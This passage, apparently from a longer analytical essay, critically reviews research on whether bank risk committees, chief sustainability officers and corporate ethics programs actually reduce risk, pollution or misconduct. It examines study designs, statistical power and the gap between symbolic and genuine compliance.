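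Risk did fall sharply at both groups of banks after the law passed, which Balasubramanyan and colleagues call strong evidence of risk reduction. But their before-and-after comparison starts in a financial crisis, so much of the fall would have happened without the law. After the usual adjustments, aggregate risk in the sample used to study committees fell by 1.1 points, but by only 0.2 points when they left out 2008 and 2009.

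Banks also used the word "risk" more often in their filings, an average of 170 times per bank in 2005 and 322 times in 2015. The increase was about as large at banks that already had a committee or risk officer as at those the law forced to add one, so it does not show what the new posts achieved.

### How large an effect the study could have missed

With only 14 treated banks, the study could have missed a real benefit from the committees. The published figures imply that the estimated effect of having any kind of committee on tail risk, meaning losses on the worst days, has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. The standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance. A study normally needs a true effect about 2.8 times its standard error to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it. Here that is 1.1 points, or about 30 percent of the median bank's tail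 risk. If the committees had cut tail risk by a fifth, the study would probably have missed it.

For committees that met the checkable requirements, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 1.1 points in tail risk to a rise of about 0.5. This is good evidence against a dramatic improvement, but it does not rule out a smaller one that a regulator would welcome. The regression discontinuity estimates are much less precise, and for the same committees they cannot rule out a fall in aggregate risk of roughly half.

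The estimates for risk officers are even less reliable. With only four treated banks, unusual events at one can change the result, and the usual formulas tend to understate the uncertainty. In his review of economics papers, Hull excluded any estimate that effectively depended on fewer than ten independent groups, and he would probably have excluded these. The sample also omits banks that failed or were taken over. If a good risk officer mainly prevents rare disasters, the effect of not having one would have been clearest at those banks.

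A longer version of the study, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (*Journal of Banking & Finance*, 2024), reached the same conclusion. The researchers summarized it in *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023). They extended the data to 2018, used five measures of risk and ran 120 versions of the analysis. The committee or officer significantly reduced risk in 3 percent of them, significantly increased it in 14 percent and had no significant effect in the other 83 percent. Because these versions reuse the same banks, they are much weaker evidence than 120 separate studies would be. But the longer data make it less likely that the first result was due to the choice of years.

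### Forced and voluntary appointments

Balasubramanyan and colleagues say they cannot tell whether a bank that voluntarily creates a risk committee becomes safer. The treated banks had not created one by 2010, when most banks of their size had. Some of their boards may have had good reason to think they did not need one. LeBow College of Business' *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2023), a summary from the university where one of the researchers works, suggests that the banks with most to gain may already have had these posts. If so, forcing the other banks to create them would do little, even if the posts work well at firms that want them.

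Alternatively, the treated banks may have complied only symbolically, creating the required committee or post but giving it no power. A regulator should then require more than a title, whereas the previous explanation implies leaving the remaining banks alone. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right, because they could see whether a post existed but not how much authority came with it. Ellul and Yerramilli instead measured the strength of risk management, and found that banks with stronger risk management had lower risk. Banks could also have taken the requirement seriously but responded in opposite ways, with some cutting back on risk and others deciding that better oversight let them take more. The average would then hide real changes at individual banks.

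*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) found that banks that created a risk committee because of Dodd-Frank did not become less risky. Banks that had created one voluntarily before the law had lower risk, especially when the committee's members had more expertise in the subject. Their risk was not lower on every measure, since they had smaller losses on the worst days but larger ordinary swings in the share price.

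If firms that chose to create a risk committee do better than firms that were forced to, the difference may reflect selection rather than the committee itself. A board that decides to create one and fills it with experts is probably becoming more careful in other ways too. Voluntary committees do not always work either. Hines and Peters (2015) studied financial institutions that formed risk committees voluntarily between 1994 and 2008 and concluded that the effect was largely symbolic.

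Stulz and colleagues also interviewed people who chair these committees. They found that the committees actively monitor management rather than simply approving its proposals, although the chairs were judging their own committees. The chairs reported spending about half of their meeting time on regulatory matters, which leaves less time to examine what the bank is doing. Comparing treated and untreated banks cannot isolate this possible drawback of a mandate, because the banks with voluntary committees had to do the same regulatory work.

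In 2018 Congress relaxed the supervision of banks with between $50 billion and $250 billion in assets, but still required them to have a risk committee. Yilmaz (2023) used difference-in-differences with data from 2015 to early 2020, and found that risk, profits and market value rose at these banks while their compliance costs fell. The committees evidently did not prevent the increase in risk, though they may have limited it.

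## Sustainability officers, ratings and measured pollution

American companies choose whether to have a chief sustainability officer, so researchers have no legal threshold like the one Dodd-Frank created for bank risk committees and must compare companies that wanted an officer with companies that did not. Some judge the results by rating agencies' scores, and others by the toxic chemicals that factories release. Their findings range from a large improvement to an increase in pollution.

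### Less harm, and a little more good

Fu, Tang and Chen (2020), in *Chief sustainability officers and corporate social (Ir)responsibility*, followed 442 S&P 500 companies from 2005 to 2014, using scores for community relations, diversity, employee relations, the environment and products. They scored responsible and irresponsible activities separately, because a company can invest in cutting its carbon emissions and pollute a river in the same year. Companies with a sustainability officer scored 1.342 units higher on responsible activities and 3.338 units lower on irresponsible ones, according to Chen's summary for managers in INSEAD Knowledge.

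Chen calls the scores standardized measures, not counts of activities. "Standardized" usually means expressed relative to how much companies typically differ. If the score for each subject is in standard deviations and the total adds up all five, a fall of 3.338 in bad conduct is about two-thirds of a standard deviation per subject, enough to move a company from the middle past about a quarter of the others. The gain of 1.342 in good conduct would move it past about a tenth. The same figures could mean much less on a different scale, so it is safer to rely on their ratio. The gap in bad conduct was about two and a half times the gap in good conduct.

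Fu and colleagues predicted this from the attention-based view. They argued that an officer draws the other executives' attention to social and environmental matters, and that executives, like most people, react more strongly to bad news than to good. In Chen's example, a company earns some goodwill for generous sick leave but draws far more condemnation if it pollutes a river or sells unsafe products. The executives therefore direct most of their new attention to stopping harm.

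The scores fit this argument, but they do not measure anyone's attention. Stopping a bad practice may be quicker than building a good program, or rating agencies may notice it sooner. To check whether attention changed, a researcher would need something like the agendas of executive meetings before and after the appointment.

The effect of a board sustainability committee is less clear. In Chen's article, a committee strengthened the officer's effect on irresponsible activities and weakened the effect on responsible ones. Chen suggests that directors and officers readily agree on what the company should stop doing, but disagree about what counts as doing good and may compete for the money to do it. In the abstract of the journal article, however, a committee strengthens both effects. The only finding common to both accounts is that a committee helps an officer reduce irresponsible activities.

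Some raters may give companies credit for the appointment itself. A study by Robert Strand found that companies with a sustainability executive in top management were more likely to be in the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, a list of companies selected for their sustainability. Peters, Romi and Sanchez (2018), in *The Influence of Corporate Sustainability Officers on Performance*, take this as a sign that the people who run the index count the officer in a company's favor. Their own study used only "concerns" from the ratings agency KLD, which are marks against a company for particular kinds of problems. They chose concerns because earlier research had found that these reflected companies' actual environmental performance better than KLD's marks for strengths did. If the same is true of the scores Fu and colleagues used, their finding on irresponsible conduct is the more believable of the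 two.

### What happened after 79 first appointments

Peters and colleagues found no average benefit from appointing a sustainability officer. They searched company filings and the internet for the first sustainability officer at each of 419 S&P 500 companies between 2002 and 2008, and found 79 appointments, 39 of them in 2007. They then counted the concerns KLD recorded about each company's environmental impact, community, human rights, employee relations, diversity and products. Companies averaged 2.4 concerns, which is another reason to doubt that a fall of 3.338 units in the other study means 3.338 fewer problems.

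The researchers then measured how the count changed over the next one to four years. They adjusted for changes in a company's size, profits and debt, and for its industry, board and chief executive. In the table of their estimates, a plus sign means that companies that appointed an officer had fewer concerns than otherwise expected. A strong record means zero or one concern in the year before the appointment.

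| Companies and officers | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All companies | −0.16 | −0.12 | −0.11 | −0.02 |
| Strong record, any officer | −0.20 | +0.07 | +0.68* | +0.92* |
| Strong record, expert | −0.14 | +0.09 | +0.44 | +0.75* |
| Strong record, non-expert | −0.31 | +0.03 | +1.13* | +1.64* |
| Weak record, any officer | −0.15 | −0.20 | −0.46 | −0.51 |
| Weak record, expert | +0.13 | +0.14 | +0.12 | −0.38 |
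| Weak record, non-expert | −0.38* | −0.44* | −0.85* | −0.60 |

*Effects in number of concerns, from Peters and colleagues. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5 percent level.*

Across all companies, the estimates are slightly negative and not significant. The published figures imply that the three-year effect could range from about 0.4 fewer concerns to 0.6 more, so if appointing an officer prevented one concern at every third company, the analysis would probably not have detected it.

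Companies with strong records improved after three years, but those with weak records did not. When a company with a weak record hired someone without expertise, that record got worse from the first year. Peters and colleagues think many of these appointments were symbolic. A company that wants to look concerned has little reason to search for a specialist, and an officer who knows little about the subject will struggle to persuade a plant manager who knows more.

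This explanation fits the results at strong companies poorly, because non-experts did twice as well as experts there. Peters and colleagues suggest that a strong company's existing staff and habits shape an inexperienced officer, which they call culture capture. That could explain why non-experts did no harm, but not why they did better than experts. If an executive's background mattered most, as upper echelons theory holds, experts should have done better at both kinds of company.

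The definition of expertise was also loose, covering any education or earlier experience in environmental or social matters, including service as a director of an organization such as the Red Cross. Such service is good preparation for some parts of the job, but it would not help much with technical questions such as which solvents to use.

The gains at strong companies probably come from very few appointments. The four-year estimates use 838 yearly observations, compared with 1,768 for the one-year estimates, and the number falls by roughly one year of data with each added year. This suggests the four-year results cover only the 20 appointments made by 2005. Nine of those officers were non-experts, split between strong and weak companies, so a gain of 1.64 concerns could reflect what happened at four or five firms.

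These companies' improvement is also hard to explain, because a company with at most one concern cannot remove 1.64 of them. Some of the gain must come either from avoiding new concerns that similar companies acquired, which would be a real achievement, or from a temporary rise in concerns in the year of the appointment. Peters and colleagues classified companies by their record in the year before the appointment but measured improvement from the year of the appointment. A company might have one concern, suffer a scandal that raises the number to three, appoint an officer in the same year, and return to one concern by the third year. It would appear in the data as a strong company whose new officer removed two concerns.

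The design also makes any benefit harder to detect. Companies counted as having appointed an officer only in the year they did so, and in later years they joined the comparison group. If officers do take three years to show results, some of the comparison companies were improving because of their own officers.

Peters and colleagues tried to correct for selection by first predicting which companies would appoint a sustainability officer. Only international operations and the company's age were significant predictors, and they say they had no good instrumental variable. They describe their results only as associations.

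The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Fu and colleagues compared companies that had an officer with companies that did not, over a period that ran to 2014 and so included officers who had served for years. Peters and colleagues looked at what happened soon after the first appointment. An officer who needs three years to change anything would appear effective in the first comparison but not in most of the second. The same pattern would appear if the officer changed nothing and the company was improving anyway.

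In the data that Peters and colleagues used, companies with a board sustainability committee did no better over the following years than companies without one. Among companies with weak records, those with a committee had 0.43 more concerns than expected after three years. The committee may not have caused this, because companies with many problems are more likely to form one, but there is little sign here that it helped.

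### Whether it matters how the officer is paid

A sustainability officer who is one of a company's five best-paid executives probably has more influence than one who is not. Black and colleagues tested whether these officers also achieve more. They compared 375 yearly observations from 2007 to 2022 in which the officer was among the top five earners with 5,187 in which the officer was not. Every company in their main sample had a sustainability officer, so the results don't show whether having one makes a difference.

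The paper, a draft from October 2024, used two scores from the rating agency Refinitiv, whose method LSEG later replaced. Companies with a highly paid officer were no more likely to maintain their general score for environmental, social and governance performance. They seemed to do a little better on the other score, which covers controversies such as scandals over pollution or labor conditions. The evidence for this was weak, since a difference that large would arise by chance up to one time in ten if pay had no effect. The abstract presents this as an improvement in sustainability performance, which is more than the results support.

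In 61 of the 375 observations the officer was also the chief executive, and in six the officer was the chief financial officer. When Black and colleagues separated these cases from the rest, no group showed a significant gain in sustainability. Chief executives have all the authority that an ordinary sustainability officer lacks, so their companies should have done best if authority were enough. But a chief executive who takes on another title has no extra time for the work and usually knows no more about pollution than before. The attention-based view would also predict little change, since the company has not added an executive.

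Companies where the chief executive or finance chief held the title had lower stock returns the following year. Black and colleagues suggest that these executives diverted money from short-term profits to sustainability, but one would then expect sustainability to have improved. Six observations are also far too few to support a conclusion about finance chiefs. Chen's article, by contrast, reports that companies that appointed an officer had a higher market value relative to their assets a year later.

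The form of pay seemed to matter more than the amount. Among officers who held no other top job, those who received an above-median share of their pay as salary, or a below-median share in stock, worked at companies with fewer later controversies. These results were much stronger statistically than the one for high pay. The share of pay in bonuses made no difference.

Black and colleagues explain this with a theory by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. When a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them, rewarding the measurable parts leads the employee to neglect the others. Suppose an officer can spend $2 million on preventing spills or leave it in this year's profits. If most of her pay is in stock, spending it costs her money, and she gets no credit if nothing spills. A fixed salary removes that conflict but gives her no financial reason to work hard.

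The theory is plausible, but stock and other equity made up 71 percent of the average highly paid officer's compensation. Some officers in the low-stock group must therefore have received most of their pay in stock, so the study partly compares officers with a large share of stock pay to officers with an even larger share. Salary also tends to be a larger share of pay when total pay is smaller, which is common at smaller companies that attract less press coverage. Black and colleagues adjusted for company size, industry and year, but they did not compare each company with itself over time. A careful board might pay its officer mainly in salary and also avoid scandals for other reasons.

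It is also unclear what their measure of controversies captures, because they define it in one place as any controversy in the following year and in another as a worse score than the year before. A company with a long-running scandal would count as a failure under the first definition but might not under the second. On this evidence, a board has some reason to avoid paying a sustainability officer mostly in stock, but little reason to expect a large salary to improve the company's conduct.

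### Pounds of toxic chemicals

Ratings depend on what a rating agency notices and how much weight it gives each factor. The Toxics Release Inventory is a more direct measure of pollution in the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency requires many industrial plants to report each year how much of certain toxic chemicals they release into the air, water and land. The figures leave out carbon dioxide, and they are imperfect because the plants measure or estimate the amounts themselves. But a company gets no credit in the inventory simply for having a sustainability officer.

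Kanashiro and Rivera (2019) used these reports to study large companies in heavily polluting industries from 2006 to 2011. Peters and colleagues put the sample at 123 firms. Kanashiro and Rivera expected companies with a sustainability officer to pollute less, because firms under that much pressure had good reason to hire someone capable and let the officer act. But they found that companies with an officer released more toxic chemicals than those without. According to Black and colleagues, the study showed that officers had a good influence on emissions only where the company faced strict environmental regulation.

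Few sustainability officers are likely to increase pollution by their own efforts, but appointing one could increase it through moral licensing. A simpler explanation is that the companies that polluted most were the most likely to appoint someone to deal with it. Kanashiro and Rivera used matching to reduce this problem, but unmeasured differences between the companies could remain.

By contrast, a later difference-in-differences study of American factories from 2000 to 2020 found that appointing a sustainability officer can reduce a factory's toxic releases by 20 percent. The reduction was especially large at factories in underserved communities, where companies have often put their dirtiest plants.

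After an appointment, factories also did more to prevent waste at the source, for instance by changing a process to use less of a toxic chemical instead of treating the chemical afterward. This may explain the fall in pollution, and it is useful evidence because many other explanations do not predict it. A plant that loses half its orders, for example, will release less without redesigning anything. However, a new chief executive could have both appointed the officer and ordered the redesign. The seminar abstract that reports the result gives no margin of error and no information on whether these factories were already becoming cleaner before the appointments, so 20 percent is best treated as a promising estimate.

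### How both results could be right

The two studies may disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Suppose a company releases 100 tons of toxic chemicals a year, appoints an officer, and cuts its releases to 80 tons, while a competitor without an officer releases 60 tons throughout. The company with an officer still pollutes more than its competitor, but researchers who compare the changes in releases will credit the officer with a 20-ton reduction. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Kanashiro and Rivera got similar results when they used the change in emissions instead of the level.

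Growth is another possible explanation. *Grow and Pollute but Invest and Clean* (2026) finds that toxic releases grew faster at plants whose parent companies had higher sales. If growing companies are also the ones that create new executive posts, their officers will seem to raise pollution. Suppose an officer persuades a company to cut its releases per ton of product by 10 percent while production rises by 30 percent. Total releases rise by 17 percent, rather than 30 percent as they would have without her. She has changed what the firm does, but people living near the plant are still breathing more of the chemical than before.

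The results may also depend on whether researchers measure pollution by company or by plant. Imagine a company with two small plants that each release 10 tons and a large one that releases 180. If the small plants cut their releases by 30 percent and the large one does nothing, a study that gives every plant equal weight would find an average cut of 20 percent. A study that adds up the company's pollution would find a cut of only 3 percent, or 6 tons out of 200. A sustainability officer might well start with the small plants, because changes there are cheaper and a mistake does less damage to production.

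The period studied also matters, because most sustainability officers were new between 2006 and 2011. Half of the first appointments Peters and colleagues found were in 2007, and the improvements they did find took at least three years. A recession in the middle of the period also reduced industrial production, and therefore pollution, by very different amounts in different industries. A study that runs to 2020 can follow the same officers for much longer.

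*Grow and Pollute but Invest and Clean* suggests that new disclosure rules and other regulation also made it more worthwhile to invest in cleaner production in the later years. If so, an officer would have found it easier to get money for a cleaner process in 2018 than in 2008. Some of the improvement would then be due to the rules, and the same officer might achieve less if they were relaxed. The most recent data in these studies end in 2022, before Weinreb Group found that fewer officers were reporting to the chief executive.

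Finally, researchers disagree about who counts as a sustainability officer. Peters and colleagues included environmental directors and vice presidents for health and safety. Black and colleagues describe the officers that Fu's and Kanashiro's teams studied as highly paid, which implies a much smaller and more powerful group. Under a narrow definition, a company whose environmental vice president has spent ten years cleaning up its plants can end up in the comparison group because she earns too little to qualify. The companies with officers will then look less impressive than they are. A broad definition includes many officers with little influence, so the average effect will be small even if a few of them achieve a great deal.

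Black and colleagues suggest that differences in pay might explain why earlier findings conflict, but they do not test this. Pay cannot explain all of the conflict, because Peters and colleagues found opposite results within a single sample, depending on the company's earlier record.

The reduction in pollution at factories is supported by a better research design and a longer period of data than the finding for 2006 to 2011. It would be more convincing with evidence on earlier trends and on what else the companies changed at the time. The 2006 to 2011 finding is still useful, mainly because of the exception Kanashiro and Rivera found.

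### When someone outside is checking

Where regulation was strict, companies with a sustainability officer performed better on pollution than companies without one, but elsewhere they performed worse. Kanashiro and Rivera argue that enforcement leads to closer monitoring of emissions and makes companies accountable for them.

The zinc factory described earlier, where the officer and the plant manager disagreed over a worn filter, shows how this might work. If no regulator tests the river, she can appeal only to the company's values and reputation, while the manager can point to the exact cost of the filter. If a regulator takes samples every month and fines the company $50,000 for each violation, she can compare that cost with the possible fines. She also knows which limits apply and when the inspector is coming, so the company has a practical reason to listen to her when it decides what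 to do about the filter.

On this account, officers and regulators make each other more effective. A fine does little good if nobody at the company understands what caused the violation, and an officer who does understand it may not get the money to fix it if the company faces no penalty.

The pattern has other possible explanations. Companies under strict regulation may appoint officers with more technical knowledge because they need someone who can deal with inspectors. They may also have started with more pollution that was cheap to remove. A regulator could also have caused both the appointment and the improvement, for example by demanding a clean-up plan with a named executive in charge.

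A better test would follow factories when some states tighten their rules and others do not. Suppose that in the states with new rules, releases fall by 15 percent at factories whose companies have an officer and by 10 percent at the rest, while in the other states they fall by 5 percent at both. The rules would then account for 10 percentage points of the reduction at companies with an officer and 5 points at companies without one. The extra 5 points would be what officers added to the rules' effect, provided that the two kinds of company would otherwise have responded alike.

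Pressure can come from investors as well as regulators. *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing* (Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma, 2026) studies the Boardroom Accountability Project, a campaign in which New York City's pension funds pressed companies to give shareholders more say over who sits on the board. The funds targeted some companies because of their effect on the climate. Using difference-in-differences, the paper finds that these companies reduced their toxic releases and greenhouse gas emissions.

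The campaign gave companies a reason to act whether or not they had a sustainability officer. Investors who can help replace directors have leverage over the company that an officer lacks, because the people she might need to criticize can fire her. But someone inside the company still has to find out which processes pollute and what changing them would cost, and a sustainability officer is an obvious person to ask.

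Campaigns like this could also explain some of the 20 percent reduction found at factories. The campaign began in 2014, during the years the factory study covers. If a company responded to investors by appointing a sustainability officer and replacing its dirtiest equipment, comparing it with companies that investors left alone would attribute to the officer a reduction that investor pressure caused. Researchers could check this by leaving out the targeted companies, or by comparing targeted companies that appointed an officer with those that did not.

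## Ethics programs and the commitment of top management

A chief executive who cares about the river can give a plant manager a reason to listen to the sustainability officer, just as an inspector who samples the water does. Researchers have studied this kind of support from top management closely in corporate ethics programs, which spread through large American companies in the 1990s as the Sentencing Guidelines began to reward them.

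A typical program has a written code of conduct, an officer in charge, a telephone line for questions and complaints, and training. In some programs, managers' appraisals also cover how they got their results, and employees who break the code lose a bonus or their job, however much they sell.

An ethics officer can write the code, arrange the training and answer the ethics hotline without changing how anyone else works, so the code and the training are easy to keep separate from daily work. Appraisal and discipline are effective only if other managers apply them, even when the head of sales has to mark down one of his best people. Managers cannot easily ignore a program that is built into ordinary decisions about appraisal, discipline and budgets. Having the right parts on paper is not quite enough, since an appraisal form can include an ethics question on which every manager gets full marks.

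### What large companies had in the mid-1990s

In 1994 three business professors telephoned the companies in the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American industrial and service firms, and asked each which officer was most responsible for ethics. They mailed questionnaires to 990 companies and got 254 back (26 percent). *Corporate Ethics Practices in the Mid-1990s* (Weaver, Treviño and Cochran 2013, a reprint of their 1999 article) describes the ethics practices these companies had and how much they used them.

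| Part of the program | Companies that had it | How much they did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Formal ethics policy | 98% | 45% of companies had employees acknowledge receiving it at least once a year |
| One officer responsible for ethics | 54% | 54% of these officers spent a tenth of their time or less on it |
| Separate ethics or compliance office | 30% | 55% of these offices had at most one full-time professional |
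| Telephone line | 51% | 25% of these lines got no more than one call a month per 10,000 employees |

*From Weaver and colleagues.*

Only 19 of the 254 companies had an officer who spent more than 90 percent of their time on ethics, according to *How Serious Is Big Business About Ethics*, a University of Delaware press release about the survey. Between a fifth and a third of employees, depending on their rank, received no ethics training.

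Chief executives did little that employees could see. Nearly half of the officers who answered worked on the same floor as the chief executive, but 20 percent said they never communicated with the chief executive about ethics, and another 46 percent said they did so once or twice a year. About a third of chief executives attended no meeting mainly about ethics, and 62 percent never gave employees a live or recorded message on the subject.

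The companies that replied had more employees on average than those that did not (25,865 against 17,637), but similar revenues, assets and profits. Companies without a program may also have been less likely to reply, in which case programs were even less extensive across the Fortune 1000 as a whole. Weaver and colleagues warn against concluding that a company with few formal arrangements is unethical. They suggest that a department head's remarks in an appraisal can matter as much as an ethics officer's in a training session.

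### Outside pressure and committed executives

The same three researchers published two papers in the *Academy of Management Journal* that tried to explain why programs differed. The first, *Corporate ethics programs as control systems* (1999), combined survey answers from Fortune 500 companies with archival records. It distinguished how extensive a program was from its orientation, meaning whether it mainly policed employees' compliance with rules or encouraged them to share the company's values. Outside factors had more influence on a program's extent, while top management's commitment to ethics had more influence on its orientation.

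Employees could sometimes guess a program's orientation from the name of its telephone line. Weaver and colleagues collected 97 names, of which 62 percent suggested reaction or control (such as "compliance hotline") and 20 percent suggested values or advice (such as "helpline"). They thought employees might hesitate to call a line they associated with policing.

There is some evidence that it matters whether an ethics program is oriented toward compliance or values. *Compliance and values oriented ethics programs* surveyed employees at one large financial company about attitudes and behavior. Employees' belief that the program was about values was associated with seven outcomes. But employees who like their company may both think well of its ethics program and report better behavior around them, whatever the program does.

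The second paper, *Integrated and decoupled corporate social performance* (1999), directly examined the gap between structure and practice. Weaver, Treviño and Cochran expected outside pressure to encourage the parts of a program that are easy to decouple from practice, and top management's commitment to encourage both those parts and the integrated ones. The survey and archival data generally supported these predictions.

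This makes sense because a regulator or journalist can ask for a copy of the code but will rarely sit in on an appraisal. A chief executive has authority over appraisals, and one who cares about ethics will probably want a code as well.

If they are right, a code is weak evidence that a company's executives are committed, because companies that are only responding to outside pressure have codes too. Suppose there are 100 companies of each kind. In each group 90 have a code, but 60 of the companies with committed executives and 20 of the others consider ethics when they appraise managers. A company with a code is then equally likely to belong to either group, while the odds are three to one that a company that appraises managers on ethics has committed executives.

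### Whether commitment comes first

People inside the companies reported both how committed their executives were and what the programs were like. Two companies could have identical programs and equally committed chief executives, yet a cheerful ethics officer at one might rate both the executive's commitment and the program's influence five out of five, while a discouraged officer at the other rates both two. Commitment and integration would then seem to go together because of the officers' moods. This problem affects the survey answers but not the archival records.

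The data also come from a single period, so they cannot show whether commitment came before integration. An ethics officer who catches an expensive fraud early may win over an indifferent chief executive. A company could also integrate its program because its lawyers insisted, and its executives could then describe themselves as committed because they could cite the program.

Outside pressure can work by strengthening top managers' commitment. A prosecution at a competitor, for example, might frighten a chief executive into taking ethics seriously. An analysis that holds commitment constant would then attribute the whole effect to the executive.

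Crilly and colleagues point out that top executives have their own perceptions and interests and do not always act in unison. If the chief executive wants honest selling but the sales director wants higher sales, the company has no single level of commitment to ethics, and salespeople are likely to follow whoever sets their targets.

These two papers explain why companies have different kinds of ethics programs. They don't show that integrated programs reduce misconduct, which is their main purpose.

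### Australian firms after an investigation

A larger survey in Australia covered the individual parts of a program in more detail. Australia's competition and consumer regulator had spent more than a decade encouraging companies to set up compliance programs for its main statute, the Trade Practices Act. The regulator could not monitor every company, and in the 2003–2004 financial year it received 48,724 complaints and inquiries and took 20 cases to court.

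Parker and Nielsen (2006), in *Do Businesses Take Compliance Systems Seriously?*, surveyed 999 of Australia's 2,500 largest employers. They asked 21 yes-or-no questions about the elements of a compliance system, and worded them to leave little room for flattering answers. Nearly half of the companies had a quarter or less of the elements, and only 6.3 percent had more than three-quarters.

Almost every company had a system for handling customers' complaints, which it would probably want for commercial reasons anyway. Other elements were much rarer:

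| Element | Companies that had it |
|---|---|
| System for handling complaints from customers | 91% |
| Written policy on complying with the act | 45% |
| Dedicated compliance function | 30% |
| Regular compliance reports from managers | 26% |
| Compliance among individual employees' performance indicators | 13% |
| Disciplined an employee for a breach in the past five years | 12% |

*From Parker and Nielsen.*

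Companies with performance measures and discipline usually had most of the other elements too, so these two are a fair sign of a serious program. A low figure for discipline is harder to interpret, because a company where nobody broke the law would have had nobody to discipline.

Parker and Nielsen also asked whether managers held values that favored compliance, how aware the organization was of the law, and what managers did in practice to ensure compliance. Awareness and practice, but not managers' values, were associated with all four groups of elements: complaints handling, communication and training, managers' accountability, and measurement and discipline. Companies with more compliance staff also scored higher on practice, although larger companies did not have significantly more of them than smaller ones.

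Good values therefore do not reliably produce a formal program. This contradicts the American finding less than it might seem to, because an executive can sincerely disapprove of price-fixing without spending any time or money to prevent it. Attending meetings and paying for staff are better evidence of commitment than approving of the law. The Australian data also come from one point in time, and Parker and Nielsen note that awareness may result from a compliance system rather than cause it.

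More surprisingly, companies that the regulator had investigated were more likely to have measurement, discipline and each of the other groups of elements except complaints handling. If outside pressure encouraged only the elements that are easy to decouple from daily operations, these companies should have been more likely to have policies and training but little else.

One explanation is that an investigation puts more direct pressure on a company than a general expectation of good behavior does. The regulator has seen the company's records and almost always insisted on a compliance program when it settled a case. Chandler similarly found that American ethics officers gained resources after trouble at their own firms. But an investigated company is also more likely to have had a breach, and therefore someone to punish, which would raise its discipline score even if its program had not changed.

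Interviews suggest that many companies bought as little compliance help as they could. Lawyers told Parker and Nielsen that clients wanted someone to give a talk but rarely paid for an audit, and that most upgraded their programs only after a problem with the regulator. These lawyers sold audits, so they had an interest in thinking that clients needed more of them. But the survey found even less in place than the lawyers had described.

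### Officers whose colleagues doubt them

An ethics officer without much support from top management has to earn cooperation from colleagues who can ignore her. *Legitimating the legitimate* (Treviño, den Nieuwenboer and colleagues, 2014) is based on interviews with 40 ethics and compliance officers about how they do this. Most had been appointed because their company needed to repair or protect its standing with outsiders, but they found that colleagues doubted whether the job was worth doing.

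One reason is that many managers believe they do not hire crooks and so have little to worry about. Another is that an ethics officer's success is invisible. In Diepenbrock's *Ethics and compliance officers face challenges to their legitimacy, study finds* (2017), a university news article, den Nieuwenboer explains that when an ethics officer does a really good job, nothing happens. The officer therefore has to justify next year's budget by pointing to scandals that did not occur, while a sales director can show the board rising sales.

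Officers therefore work at being taken seriously, which the study calls legitimacy work. Some avoid the word "ethics," which they call the "e-word," and talk about business principles or integrity instead. They also report how many people they have trained and how many calls the hotline received. Den Nieuwenboer points out that the number of calls is as ambiguous as Chandler's count of complaints.

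These tactics could help or hurt. A manager who ignores advice about "ethics" may listen when the same advice is presented as good business practice, in which case the officer has changed a decision. But an officer who has to justify her budget with training numbers will arrange more training, including for people who don't need it. The program can then drift toward means–ends decoupling, where everybody works hard on something that has little to do with preventing fraud.

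Adobor (2006), in *Exploring the Role Performance of Corporate Ethics Officers*, describes a further difficulty, the conflicting expectations placed on the officer. Employees may see the officer as an investigator, top managers may want a private adviser, and directors may want someone who will report on those same managers. A manager whom the officer has investigated may be less willing to ask for advice later. Adobor proposes a theory of what would help but does not test it. Still, a friendlier manner will not remove the conflict, because it is built into the job.

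The 40 interviews describe how officers experience their work and are enough to reveal a common problem, but they cannot show how effective the tactics are. Officers who failed to persuade anyone may have left the job, and those who remain may give their own persistence too much credit.

### A program that hid misconduct

A decoupled program can do harm as well as waste money. MacLean and Behnam (2010), in *The Dangers of Decoupling*, studied a large financial services firm where deceptive sales practices had become widespread. The firm had separated its compliance program from its core business. MacLean and Behnam argue that the program created a "legitimacy façade," which allowed the deception to become established practice. When the deception came to light, the firm lost the good standing with outsiders that the program had helped to protect.

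In a sales office, for example, a new agent might spend a morning in training on honest selling. That afternoon, an experienced colleague shows him how to present a life insurance policy as a savings plan, and at the end of the month their manager congratulates the colleague. The agent learns that nobody applies the training to sales. Meanwhile, the training records reassure outsiders who ask, so questions that might expose the practice come later than they would at a firm with no program.

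MacLean and Behnam built their theory from this one case. They chose a firm where misconduct was already known to be widespread, and would not have studied a neglected compliance program at a firm with honest salespeople. The same sales targets might also have produced the same deception without any compliance program, so the case cannot show how much the façade contributed to it.

*When Organizations Don't Walk Their Talk* (MacLean, Litzky and Holderness, 2015) later looked for the pattern more widely, surveying 182 professionals in the pharmaceutical and financial industries. Where companies had adopted ethics programs without carrying them out, employees thought less of the programs, felt that the company had broken its commitments to them, and were more cynical. Unethical behavior was also more common. Hypocrisy at the top could plausibly make employees cynical, but cynical employees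 could also be more likely to notice hypocrisy, and widespread misconduct could make a program look hollow.

*The Criminalization of Compliance* (2017), a law review article, argues that compliance programs modeled on criminal law can encourage the misconduct they are meant to prevent. People who commit corporate crimes usually think of themselves as good people, and need a rationalization to keep that belief. They can find one more easily if they see the company's rules and punishments as illegitimate. Discipline is therefore an uncertain sign of integration. If a company fires a junior clerk over an expense claim but overlooks its best salesman's lies, employees are likely to see its disciplinary system as unfair.

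A program may still be most useful where the temptation to break the rules is strongest. Ethical Systems' *The Ethics "Fix"* describes a 2014 study of 974 employees by Ann Tenbrunsel and colleagues. Formal arrangements such as training and advice lines were associated with less deception only where employees were under strong informal pressure to break the rules. They made little difference where the informal culture was already honest. This seems to conflict with the case of the financial firm, where there was presumably plenty of such pressure and the program did not stop the deception. Both findings could be true if formal arrangements help under pressure only when managers act on what they learn from them.

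### How a ceremonial structure becomes real

Ethics programs that companies start for show can become genuine. The company still has to hire someone to write the policies and answer the phone, and the person best qualified for that job often believes in the work.

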